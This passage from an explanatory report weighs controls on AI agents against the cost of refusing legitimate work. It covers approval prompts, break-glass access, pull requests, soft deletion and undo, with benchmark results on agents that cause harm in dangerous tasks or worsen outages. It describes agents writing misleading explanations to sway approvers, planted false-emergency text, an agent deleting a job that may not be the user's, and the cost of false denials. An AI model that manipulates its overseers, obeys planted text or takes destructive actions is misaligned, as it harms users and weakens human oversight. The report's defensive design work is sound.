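Asking users to approve more work at once, less often, may help. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. *Aegis OS* (2026) lets a coding agent work on a private copy of the files and asks for approval once, before the changes take effect. In 50 scripted runs with 1,500 tool calls, this reduced the number of prompts by 94%, to one per run. The test did not measure whether people answer that one prompt well. The design also requires tasks that can be done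 on a copy, so it suits code better than a live cluster.

An agent may be able to influence the approval. Mouzouni recommends a separate approval channel, which would also require its own login factor. Mouzouni surveyed the published security designs of four large companies' agent platforms and found that none enforces this separation.

Even with a separate channel, the agent can write a misleading explanation. Anthropic removes the agent's messages from what the classifier reads, so the agent can't argue for a bad action. People who approve actions usually don't have this protection. If the approval prompt showed the exact call and its computed effects, such as the resources Terraform would delete, they could judge the action by more than the agent's account.

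### Emergency access, pull requests and soft deletion

Emergency access, often called break-glass access, is a separate account with broad permissions that an engineer may use when the normal controls prevent an urgent repair. Its use should raise an alert and lead to a review. It limits the delay from a false denial to the time an engineer needs to notice the problem and take over, which may be long at night. The agent shouldn't have this access, because an attacker could then plant text about a false emergency to get the agent to use it.

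OpenAI's Codex has a much narrower override. A user can select a recently refused action and approve that exact action for one retry, but the approval doesn't cover similar actions later. This suits false denials well because it corrects the mistake without permanently weakening the rule. However, someone must be present and recognize that the refusal was wrong.

A pull request, where a person reviews the agent's proposed change before it takes effect, lets the agent finish its part without permission to change the live system. The code repository's history also makes the change easy to reverse. Anthropic relies on such history when it lets Claude Code edit project files without consulting the classifier. Pull requests work well for changes like a lasting correction to a service's memory limit, but during an outage the fix has to wait for the reviewer.

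Soft deletion hides data immediately but destroys it only after a waiting period, like the 48 hours that Railway introduced. An administrator can worry less about mistakes when allowing a cleanup task to delete data. The data still takes up space during the waiting period, which matters when the incident is a full disk. A service also stops working as soon as its database is hidden, even if someone can restore the database later.

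### Undo

Undo extends the same idea to other changes. STRATUS, an agent system for repairing cloud services, can reverse a repair that makes matters worse and then try a different one. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested STRATUS, Claude Code and Codex on 90 simulated failures. The combinations of agent and model fixed between 40.4% and 78.5% of the failures. These results are for whole agents, so they don't show how much undo contributed.

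Wu and colleagues provide a more direct test, with less encouraging results. They compared CAPER with YoloFS, which shows the agent a summary of file changes after each command and lets the agent reverse them. Both ran inside Claude Code on the 102 dangerous tasks:

| | YoloFS (agent decides whether to undo) | CAPER (separate model decides before changes are final) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that ended in harm | 35.3% | 6.9% |
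| Tasks completed safely | 22.5% | 40.2% |

In 36 of the YoloFS runs, the agent never reversed anything, and 33 of those ended in harm. The agent was often a poor judge of the result of a command it had just run. YoloFS also expects a person to review the accumulated changes before they become final, and that review might have caught more of the damage.

Some effects can't be reversed. An agent can't recall a password it has sent to an outside server, and a site can't recover the processor time that a useless job consumed. Undoing changes is also harder on shared systems because other people keep working. If an agent restores a shared directory to its state ten minutes ago, it also erases whatever Alice's colleagues have written there since. An undo has to reverse only the agent's own changes, and someone must notice the damage while that is still possible.

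Allowing repairs freely can make an outage worse even when the repairs stay within bounds. In SRE-Marathon, one method using the model Kimi K2.5 left users with about 50% more failed and slow requests than when no agent acted, though only 1.5% of its actions fell outside the affected services. With another model, the same method slightly improved the service. Single runs on live systems are noisy, but Tian and colleagues found similar deterioration with several other methods on Kimi K2.5.

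### Which actions to refuse

The choice depends on how a mistake in each direction compares. Let *h* be the chance that a requested action is harmful, *H* the loss if the check allows it, and *C* the loss from refusing a legitimate action. Refusal is the better choice when

*h* × *H* > (1 − *h*) × *C*

Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful and that each false denial prolongs an outage by ten minutes. Refusing all of them is then worthwhile if the harmful action would do more harm than about seven days of outage. Deleting the only copy of a database could easily do that much harm, but a bad restart that the system reverses within five minutes would not.

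An attacker can make *h* much larger by planting the request, so past experience is a poor guide to any action an attacker would want. This is the best argument for strict refusal of actions that send data outside, read another tenant's files, destroy storage or backups, or weaken permissions and logging. The damage is large and hard to reverse, and it often falls on people who didn't start the agent. Anthropic takes this approach to data leaks. Its classifier should never approve them, and a user who wants to send the data has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

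Strict refusal can also do little harm when a person can easily supply the missing information. Anthropic gives the example of a user who said "cancel my job". The agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to someone else. If the check blocks the deletion, the user only has to name the right job.

Permissive checks with undo are better suited to repairs such as restarting a service, adding copies of it, or returning to the previous version. During an outage, *C* is high, and a good undo keeps *H* low. The system should record the earlier state, make one change at a time, check the service's health from outside the agent, and automatically reverse the change if the service gets worse. Limits on the number of attempts would still apply.

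| Action | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read logs in the task's own project | Allow | Little harm, and every diagnosis needs it |
| Submit a short test job | Allow within a total budget | The cost is small but not refundable |
| Restart a service or return to its last version | Allow, with a health check and undo | Delay prolongs the outage |
| Change a service's lasting configuration | Pull request | Review is worth the wait when nothing is broken |
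| Delete files that the task created | Soft deletion | Mistakes are recoverable |
| Delete a production database or its backups | Refuse, and leave it to a person | The loss may be permanent |
| Send data outside or open another tenant's files | Refuse unless a person approved that exact transfer or file | Nobody can recall a leak |

The default may change with the details of an action. Rolling a service back to its previous version is normally easy to reverse, but if the newer version has already converted the database to a new format, the older one may be unable to read the database or may damage it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves, even though auto mode did better than the testers in its study.
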